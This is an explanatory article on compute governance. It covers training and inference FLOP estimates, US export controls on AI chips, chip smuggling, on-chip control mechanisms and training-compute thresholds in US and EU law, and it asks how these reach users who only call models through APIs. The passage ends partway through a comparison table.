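# Compute governance and access to AI models: controls on chips, clouds and training runs, and what they miss when models are served through APIs

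## Compute governance and the three ways of getting compute

Compute governance is the use of computing power, or "compute", as a point of control over artificial intelligence. Compute can refer to a stock of chips or a number of operations. Governments practise compute governance when they restrict exports of AI chips, subsidise computing for universities, or place legal duties on developers whose models took more than a stated amount of compute to train. They can use compute this way because the most capable AI systems need very large amounts of specialised hardware, which is easier to find, count and withhold than software or know-how.

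Most compute rules concern people who own chips, rent them, or train models on them. Most people who use AI do none of these things, but send requests to a model on a company's machines through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anyone who designs or judges a compute rule has to ask what it applies to, where it sets its limits, who checks compliance, and how it fails. The harder question is how far control over chips, clouds and training runs extends to who may use a model, when the user neither owns nor rents the hardware.

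### Training and inference

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer's chips process an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), predict each next token, and adjust the weights to improve the predictions. Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the model takes in a user's text and generates new tokens one at a time.

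The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: a single addition or multiplication. FLOP on its own is a total, while FLOP/s is a rate, the speed of a chip. Two rules of thumb turn the size of a model into FLOP, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

- Training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens.
- Inference takes about 2 × active parameters for each token.

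The 2 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token that passes through the network. Training includes this forward pass and adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute, because the chips must compute gradients for each layer's inputs as well as its weights. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight coding model, includes this derivation. Adding 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass gives 6 for training.

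The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Parameters that a token doesn't use require no operations, so the model's total size overstates the compute needed to run or train it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that these designs leave open which compute a rule should count. Both rules of thumb also omit the work of comparing each token with the earlier text in its context. In Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, the ratio of this work to the rest is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width. For a model 10,000 units wide, a context of 1,000 tokens adds less than 1 per cent to the compute, but a context of 120,000 tokens doubles it.

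The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers on estimating training compute under the EU's AI Act apply the training formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Running the same model takes 7.6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, so a thousand-token answer takes about a ten-billionth of the training compute. Dividing one formula by the other shows that the total compute used to run a model overtakes its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, here about ten trillion. Inference already outweighed training across the industry by the early 2020s, with company estimates of its share ranging from 60 per cent of machine-learning energy use at Google to 90 per cent of the workload at Amazon's cloud business.

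The Commission accepts a second method, based on hardware: number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × the fraction of that speed actually achieved. One model in its examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed 50 per cent of peak, that makes 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A cloud company can make a fair estimate of a customer's total from the chip-hours it bills, without knowing anything about the model, including the parameter and training token counts that a developer can keep private.

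### Four properties and three purposes

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024), a report by nineteen researchers, is the standard statement of the case for governing compute. A month later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applied its framework to cloud providers, which would act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Other writers confusingly cite both works as "Heim et al. (2024)", perhaps because Heim is listed first on a short summary of the February report, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues).

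Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and find that only compute scores high on four properties together. It is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its owner needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, while no comparable measure exists for a research team's talent.

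The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote their report, one Dutch company, ASML, made all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. This concentration is a feature of the industry at a particular time rather than of the hardware itself, and Sastry and colleagues accept that it could change.

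These properties serve three purposes. Visibility means that policymakers know who is developing and using advanced AI. For this purpose, US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Allocation means steering AI capability towards some people or projects and away from others. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) presents a version of the framework for general readers. It suggests giving time on publicly owned machines, such as those of the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States, to researchers working on climate, public health or defence against AI misuse.

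Enforcement means preventing or responding to violations of rules. In one scheme Sastry and colleagues describe, a developer who wants to run a model at large scale on rented chips must first submit the results of an audit, and the cloud company cuts off the developer's access if it detects a violation. Sastry and colleagues would rather have regulators set the conditions than cloud companies, because cloud companies earn money by granting access.

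The paper presents these schemes as possibilities for study, and its authors disagree about which are desirable. Several authors worked at OpenAI, a developer with an obvious stake in the rules, and the summary acknowledges that suspicion for this reason is healthy.

In most industries the law regulates how a product is used, not its ingredients. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why this would not be enough for AI. First, a single copy of a model runs on modest hardware, so once the weights leak or the developer publishes them, nobody can reliably find every place the model is running. Second, some harms don't depend on how much a model is used. One user with a design for a new pathogen can spread it as widely as a thousand users could. They conclude that AI needs rules on development as well as deployment, and that compute is the best available means of regulating development.

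The first reason has much less force for a model that only its developer serves. Barring theft, the weights have not left the developer, and one company knows every machine that runs them. The second reason applies in full, and it also counts against compute controls, because a dangerous request can use little compute. Sastry and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they write that compute governance will be less effective for small deployments because an individual can run a great deal of inference on far less compute than training requires.

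### Owning, renting and calling

According to Sastry and colleagues, anyone who wants to use AI chips must either possess them or rent them. Renting usually means infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a compute provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, supplies machines over a network and the customer runs whatever it likes on them. Software typically divides the provider's hardware into virtual machines and keeps each customer's code and data separate. A customer can also rent a "bare metal" server and manage all the software on it, though the provider still controls the network. In either case, the provider's management system records which customer is using which machines for billing.

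Calling a model through an API is a third way to benefit from compute. The caller sends text, receives tokens and pays by the token. The caller does not choose the program that runs or receive the weights, and may not know what kind of chip ran the model. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, but add that their methods could help if regulators wanted to cover these services.

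| | Who holds the chips | Who holds the weights | Who sees the user | What others can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | The user | The user | The seller, at the time of sale | Future sales, but not chips already delivered |
| Renting machines (IaaS) | The compute provider | The customer, on the rented machines | The compute provider, which sees the account, the chip-hours and the network traffic, but not normally the code or data | The machines, at any time, but not weights that the customer has copied elsewhere |
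| Calling a model through an API | The model provider, or a compute provider from which it rents | The model provider | The model provider, which handles the account, the requests and the answers | Access to the model, for one account or one request, but not answers already given |

The rows on owning and renting draw on a comparison in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a submission to the US Department of Commerce on its export controls. Heim and Egan argued that control over a physical chip largely ends with the sale. The seller's government can choose the country of first delivery, but it can't directly control resale or what the buyer computes. A compute provider can repeatedly check a customer's identity, monitor the volume of use, and switch the machines off. For this reason, Heim and Egan advised against a blanket ban and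 favored letting foreign customers keep renting American machines under supervision. The supervision they had in mind was coarse, because the volume of use can indicate a project's scale, and perhaps its risk, but not its purpose.

An API allows finer control still, because the company running it handles the content of each request. That control belongs to the model provider, which often rents its chips from a separate compute provider, as OpenAI did from Microsoft and Anthropic did from Amazon and Google when Heim and colleagues wrote. The compute provider's records then list the model provider as the customer, and the millions of people who send requests appear only as traffic. If a software firm builds a product on the API, the model provider in turn knows the firm but not the firm's users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats this separation of roles as the main structural difference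 between governing inference and governing training: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who queries it are generally three different parties, and a rule may need to restrain any of them.

### The four properties of an API call

A data centre that serves a popular model is as conspicuous as one that trains models, and a government can find it by the same means. A single API call, however, is visible only in the model provider's logs. By the inference formula, a thousand-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is less than half a second of work for one H100 at half its peak speed. It would take 500 billion such answers to reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the revoked American order. The small size of each call also changes what identity checks involve. Ansari points out that checks on training customers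 concern a few large firms with long-running jobs, while checks on API users must handle a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by software.

Access to a model is still excludable when the model is served through an API, and exclusion can be more precise. A provider can turn away one account and keep serving the others, as long as it knows who is behind each account. Sastry and colleagues rated trained models only medium on excludability, against high for compute, and weights are hard to recall once they leave the provider's servers. While the weights stay there, the provider can exclude people about as firmly as a chip's owner can. A government that controls only the supply of chips can limit the provider's hardware, which affects all users together, but it needs the provider's help to exclude a particular user.

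API calls are easy to count, and providers already count them for billing. Sastry and colleagues call compute the "currency" of access to language models because the price per token roughly tracks the compute behind it. To convert tokens into FLOP, an outsider needs the number of active parameters, which companies may keep secret, and no single provider knows what a user consumes elsewhere. Although training compute is a tolerable proxy for what a model can do, the compute in a user's requests is a poor proxy for what the user is doing with it. Sastry and colleagues caution that some inferences, and some users, carry far higher risks than others. In Ansari's survey of compute thresholds in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, every threshold attaches its duties to training and none to inference.

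For an API caller, the concentration that matters is how many companies offer the model. The chips behind the API come from the same few factories as any others, but the caller never deals with that supply chain. Sastry and colleagues rated trained models high on concentration, and when a developer keeps a model on its own servers, that firm is the only supplier, which is a narrower bottleneck than any in the chip industry. If the developer publishes the weights, any company with suitable chips can serve the model, and a user refused by one provider can go to another.

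## Controlling who may own AI chips

Control over a chip largely ends when it is sold, so a government that wants to decide who owns AI chips has to act before the sale. Under export controls, the government chooses a measure of performance and the level at which a chip counts as advanced, then lists the destinations and owners it distrusts. Sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to any of them. The government then tries to track where the chips have gone, which has been the hardest part.

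The United States has the most developed system for controlling who may own AI chips. Its rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

### Total processing performance

The American measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs the controls, uses this formula:

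TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each multiply-accumulate consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the number of bits used to store each number. Chipmakers' published speeds usually include the doubling already, so for those the formula is trillions of operations per second × bit length.

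The H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it performs at most about 1,979 trillion, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The scores are nearly equal because halving the bit length roughly doubles the chip's speed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, lists two thresholds for the strictest category of chips: a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine. An H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

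An H100 has the same TPP whoever uses it and whether it trains a model or answers questions. Memory speed comes a little closer to distinguishing training from inference. A chip must keep reading the model's weights from memory as it generates tokens, so memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its faster memory makes it better at inference. In December 2024, BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor, which it described as critical to both training and inference at scale. Limits on memory may restrict inference more than training, but they apply whatever the owner runs.

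### Country tiers and a control on weights

BIS imposed its first controls on AI chips in October 2022. Sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips, or certain equipment for making them, to China. BIS expected the chips to help China's military design weapons and make faster decisions, and to help its security services monitor citizens.

In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to more countries. It also applied them to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which the regulations call Country Group D:5, include China. BIS later cited reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions.

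The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further and required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country. Buyers in the United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally obtain chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. For China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, BIS kept its "presumption of denial", which means that it refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. The rest of the world received allowances in TPP:

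| Allowance | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, up to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved data-centre company in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A government could double its country's allowance by promising to protect the chips. BIS gave approved companies separate allowances, sized to keep their clusters about 12 months behind what it expected a developer to need for the most advanced models. The largest American cloud companies could apply for a broader approval, which required them to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the allied group.

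All these allowances limit speed, not total computation. A country that ran 50,000 H100s together at half their peak speed would complete 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold for the most advanced models, in about seven weeks. BIS was relying on frontier models to keep advancing beyond what such a country could train. The country could instead use its whole allowance for inference.

The rule also controlled model weights, under the classification 4E091. Exporters needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model (one whose weights the developer hasn't published) if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS would normally have refused licences for destinations outside the allied group, because a single leak could let copies spread anywhere. It exempted open-weight models, and also any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have much reason to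 steal it. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as open models improved. Developers could also fine-tune an open model without bringing it under the control, provided the fine-tuning used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the model's training compute, whichever was higher.

The rule deliberately added no restrictions on API access. BIS wanted to keep the most valuable weights and the largest clusters in places it trusted, while people elsewhere used the models over a network. A company in a country with a small allowance could still call the best American model without owning a chip. The rule did try in one place to separate training from other work, by requiring chip buyers in the allied group to certify that they wouldn't rent outsiders enough capacity to train a model covered by 4E091. Because the same chips could do both, the separation depended on the buyer's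 promise.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS said that it would not enforce it. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule overly complex and bureaucratic, and it promised something simpler. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and the law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it.

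### Selling H200s to China

The next substantial change loosened the controls on China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. An applicant has to meet several conditions:

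- **Supply:** The exports must not delay orders from American customers. The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau must not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must check the specifications of every shipment before it leaves the country, though it may test a sample.
- **Remote users:** The applicant must list every intended infrastructure-as-a-service customer that is located in, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Military users and other barred parties may not have remote access to the chips.
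- **Trained models:** A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without permission. It also may not give a barred party remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips.

The laboratory can confirm what a chip is, but the conditions on users depend on the buyer's disclosures and promises. BIS reserves the right to check by any method it thinks appropriate.

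The condition on trained models covers more than owning and renting chips. If a Chinese cloud company trained a chatbot on H200s and let a military institute send it questions, the company would break the condition even though the institute never touched the chips or the weights. The wording is narrower for a model that was trained elsewhere and is only run on H200s. The institute would then be in breach only if sending a request counts as remote access to the chip, and the rule doesn't define remote access. The list of remote users doesn't help much either, since it includes only customers who rent machines.

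The policy applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. Chinese-owned companies that want chips for data centres in other countries still face a presumption of denial, so a company might obtain H200s for Shanghai but be refused them for Malaysia.

By then, exporters were unsure whether the control on foreign subsidiaries was still in force. It dated from 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule had moved much of it into a new part of the regulations that BIS had said it wouldn't enforce. On 31 May 2026 BIS said in guidance that the requirement had never lapsed. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a licence is needed for any destination outside the United States if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an embargoed country. The guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice. Exporters therefore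 have to trace who ultimately owns a customer, but they can't tell from ownership who will use the customer's machines.

Replacing the AI Diffusion Rule took longer. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. BIS formally rescinded the old rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the new rule removed most of the old one, including 4E091, which left closed weights without a control of their own. It also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Bureau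 of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) focuses on another part of the rule, a licence requirement aimed at data centres that give Chinese-owned companies substantial remote use of chips.

### Smuggling

A licence requirement only works on sellers who apply for licences, and many chips have reached China without one. In an early estimate extrapolated from known cases, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025).

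*Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives much larger figures for the period up to the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, a unit that converts other chips into the number of H100s with the same performance. Including undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimates a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The range is wide because most of the total is inferred rather than drawn from known cases.

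Customs records can also be used to check for smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, but customs figures don't show what was inside the servers.

The criminal cases show how prosecutors believe the methods work. In March 2026 the US government charged three people over servers they had allegedly diverted to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an alleged scheme that used false documents and dummy servers to fool inspectors. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* describes a separate group, who allegedly tried to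 buy chips in California and send them to China through Thailand.

Insiders have come under suspicion too. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) relays that one of the accused is a senior Nvidia manager, and that this is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports. Two months later US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

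### Registries, location checks and on-chip limits

Several proposals would keep a chip under some control after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also by Ansari, sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms labeled "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" mechanisms are only concepts.

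A chip registry would give every advanced chip a unique ID and record its owners from manufacture to disposal. Registering chips at the source is practical because few factories make them. It is harder to confirm later that a chip is where the registry lists it. An inspector who only counts boxes can mistake a dummy for a server, but can detect the dummy with a cryptographic challenge that requires a key held only by the registered chip.

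Location checks build on the same idea. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by placing equipment closer to the server to answer for the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up a network of several dozen servers and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. The H100 already has secure hardware that could produce the replies. The check can't reveal who is using the chip, which could be in Malaysia but used remotely by a customer in Shanghai.

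Other mechanisms would build limits into the chip. A meter would count operations and stop the chip when its allowance ran out. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another design puts a single guard processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The cheapest option adapts the performance counters that H100s already have, but these were built for debugging and are the easiest to defeat. An off-switch would require the chip to receive a new cryptographic licence from time to time. Without one, the chip would stop or, in one version, slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

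Limiting the links between chips is the only proposal here that is meant to allow inference while preventing large training runs. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a much smaller group can serve a finished model. One scheme would allow fast connections within an approved group of chips but limit connections beyond it to less than 1 gigabyte per second. However, newer training methods need much less communication. Start-ups have used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training.

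| Mechanism | Readiness in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Can it tell training from inference? | Can it tell one end user from another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Currently deployable | No, except through the buyer's promises | It identifies the buyer, and remote users only if the buyer names them |
| Analysis of customs data | Currently deployable | No | No |
| Chip registry | Near-term | No | It identifies the owner only |
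| Location check | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | No | No |
| Operation meter | Requires R&D | No, a count alone is the same for both | No |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits on cluster size | Partly, by hindering large training runs | No |
| Off-switch or remote disablement | Requires R&D; remote disablement is politically speculative | No | No, it stops the chip for everyone |

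The political rating for remote disablement reflects the power it would give to a few chip-producing states, above all the United States. Ansari argues that these devices needn't be impossible to break. For companies and criminal groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A national laboratory could probably break the security of a single chip, but doing so thousands of times is impractical, and good hardware would leave evidence of tampering for inspectors.

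Time is a bigger obstacle. According to one estimate in the taxonomy, on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough new chips to replace old ones. If work began at the end of 2026, the controls would therefore come into wide use between 2032 and 2034, and they would not affect chips already in China.

### Slower rivals or self-sufficient ones

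Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. People still disagree about whether the controls slow Chinese AI more than they speed up Chinese chipmaking.

China's output of AI chips is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't obtain foreign memory. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. He adds that Huawei's newest chip still lags the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

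Against this, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by giving the rival an incentive to innovate faster, while lenient controls are easy to evade. The paper also reports one assessment that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs, which is hard to reconcile with Feith's comparison.

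The effect of keeping Nvidia out of China depends largely on what limits Huawei's growth. If Huawei lacks customers, the controls give it the orders it needs to grow, and H200 sales would slow it down. If it lacks memory and chipmaking equipment, it can already sell everything it makes, and each imported H200 adds to China's total. Epoch AI's forecast depends heavily on Huawei's access to foreign memory, which suggests that supply is the constraint. That supports the controls for the next few years. The forecast is weaker evidence about the 2030s, because sales in a protected market could pay for the factories that China lacks today.

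The effect of export controls on Chinese AI companies is also hard to isolate. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that both the controls and a shortage of capital limit these companies' access to compute. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. Even without controls, Chinese companies would probably own fewer chips than American ones.

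The gap between Chinese and American models is narrower than the gap in hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad, compared with a world total of about 20 million. Yet Chan places the best Chinese models only "several months or more" behind American ones. A shortage of chips also limits how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve, and the company decides which to cut first.

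## Setting a training-compute threshold

Unlike export controls, which apply to chips regardless of what the owner runs on them, a training-compute threshold applies to a model. If training took more than a stated number of operations, the developer has legal duties, regardless of where the chips were or who owned them. The number of operations doesn't depend on whether users download the weights or reach the model through an API, so a threshold can cover a model that never leaves its developer's servers.

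Anyone drafting such a rule has to choose the number, define which operations count, decide who reports and when, attach duties, and provide for later changes. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. By the training formula, the run takes:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A training run of about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations is 4 per cent short of the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but almost ten times the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act.

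### Choosing the number

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compares possible thresholds with the frontier, which in mid-2024 meant models trained with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. A threshold above the frontier, like the American order's, covers only the next generation of models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. A threshold at the frontier, like the EU's, also lets governments check what developers claim about their current models. A threshold below the frontier leaves a margin of safety but burdens companies whose models may turn out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in rented H100 time and a run of 10²⁵ about $7 million, so most universities and small firms fell below even the lower threshold.

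Neither number marks a known point at which models become dangerous. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) found that no government had justified choosing its number over a larger or smaller one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) gives an example that suggests why thresholds are hard to justify. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and other abilities appeared at other scales.

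The choice of threshold depends partly on how many models a regulator can examine. Pistillo and colleagues count two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time they wrote. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

A single threshold also works badly for some kinds of model. Models trained mainly on biological sequences need much less compute, so the American order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for them. Hooker reports that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded this threshold by a factor of six, although the models near or above it did not seem decidedly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

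### Deciding which operations count

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Some of the training text may be synthetic, meaning a model wrote it.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. Scaling laws, which relate compute to a model's prediction error, are based on pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the compute, and rarely more than 14 per cent. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would require constant re-measurement.

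The argument that post-training compute is too small to count has weakened as developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning, and lawmakers chose to include it anyway. SB 53 counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The AI Act counts compute used for all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, explicitly including synthetic data generation.

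In the example, reinforcement learning that used 5 per cent as much compute as pre-training would raise the total to 1.008 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model would then cross SB 53's threshold, but it would stay below it if the law counted compute as Heim and Koessler recommend. Using a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text would take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting that compute would also push the total past 10²⁶ FLOP, but SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

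A developer this close to a threshold may not know which side it is on. Under the European Commission's guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30 per cent. For 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that allows anything from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶. The whole range is above the EU's threshold, but the American threshold falls within it.

Unlike TPP, these thresholds count every operation equally, whatever its bit length, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly halves the training time but doesn't change the count. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler recommend the broader word "operations", in case developers move to integer arithmetic.

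Hooker argues that training compute is harder to count for systems that combine several models. For a mixture-of-experts model, she would count the training of every expert, as the training formula does when the experts train together. But a company can also train models separately and then average their weights or run them in sequence, and the rules she examined didn't specify whether to add up the compute used to train each one.

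Compute thresholds can also apply when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so few modifiers would reach either limit.

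None of these rules counts the inference a company runs for its users, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that extra inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it.

### Reporting and duties

Developers plan large runs carefully, so they can estimate the total compute before training begins, and a law can use that estimate to get early warning. The EU requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once its model crosses the threshold or the provider knows that it will. SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

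Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about planned and current training, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in 23 days at half its peak speed. Heim and Koessler note that the cluster rule depended only on possessing the machines, which could serve users as well as train models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

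The AI Act attaches heavier duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which it presumes pose "systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the hardware. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine providers from August 2026.

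SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These companies must publish their safety frameworks. Every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the Assembly committee. The law also provides for reports on catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so some duties apply before any customer has access.

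New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act was due to take effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Training threshold | Status | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Inference for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not counted |
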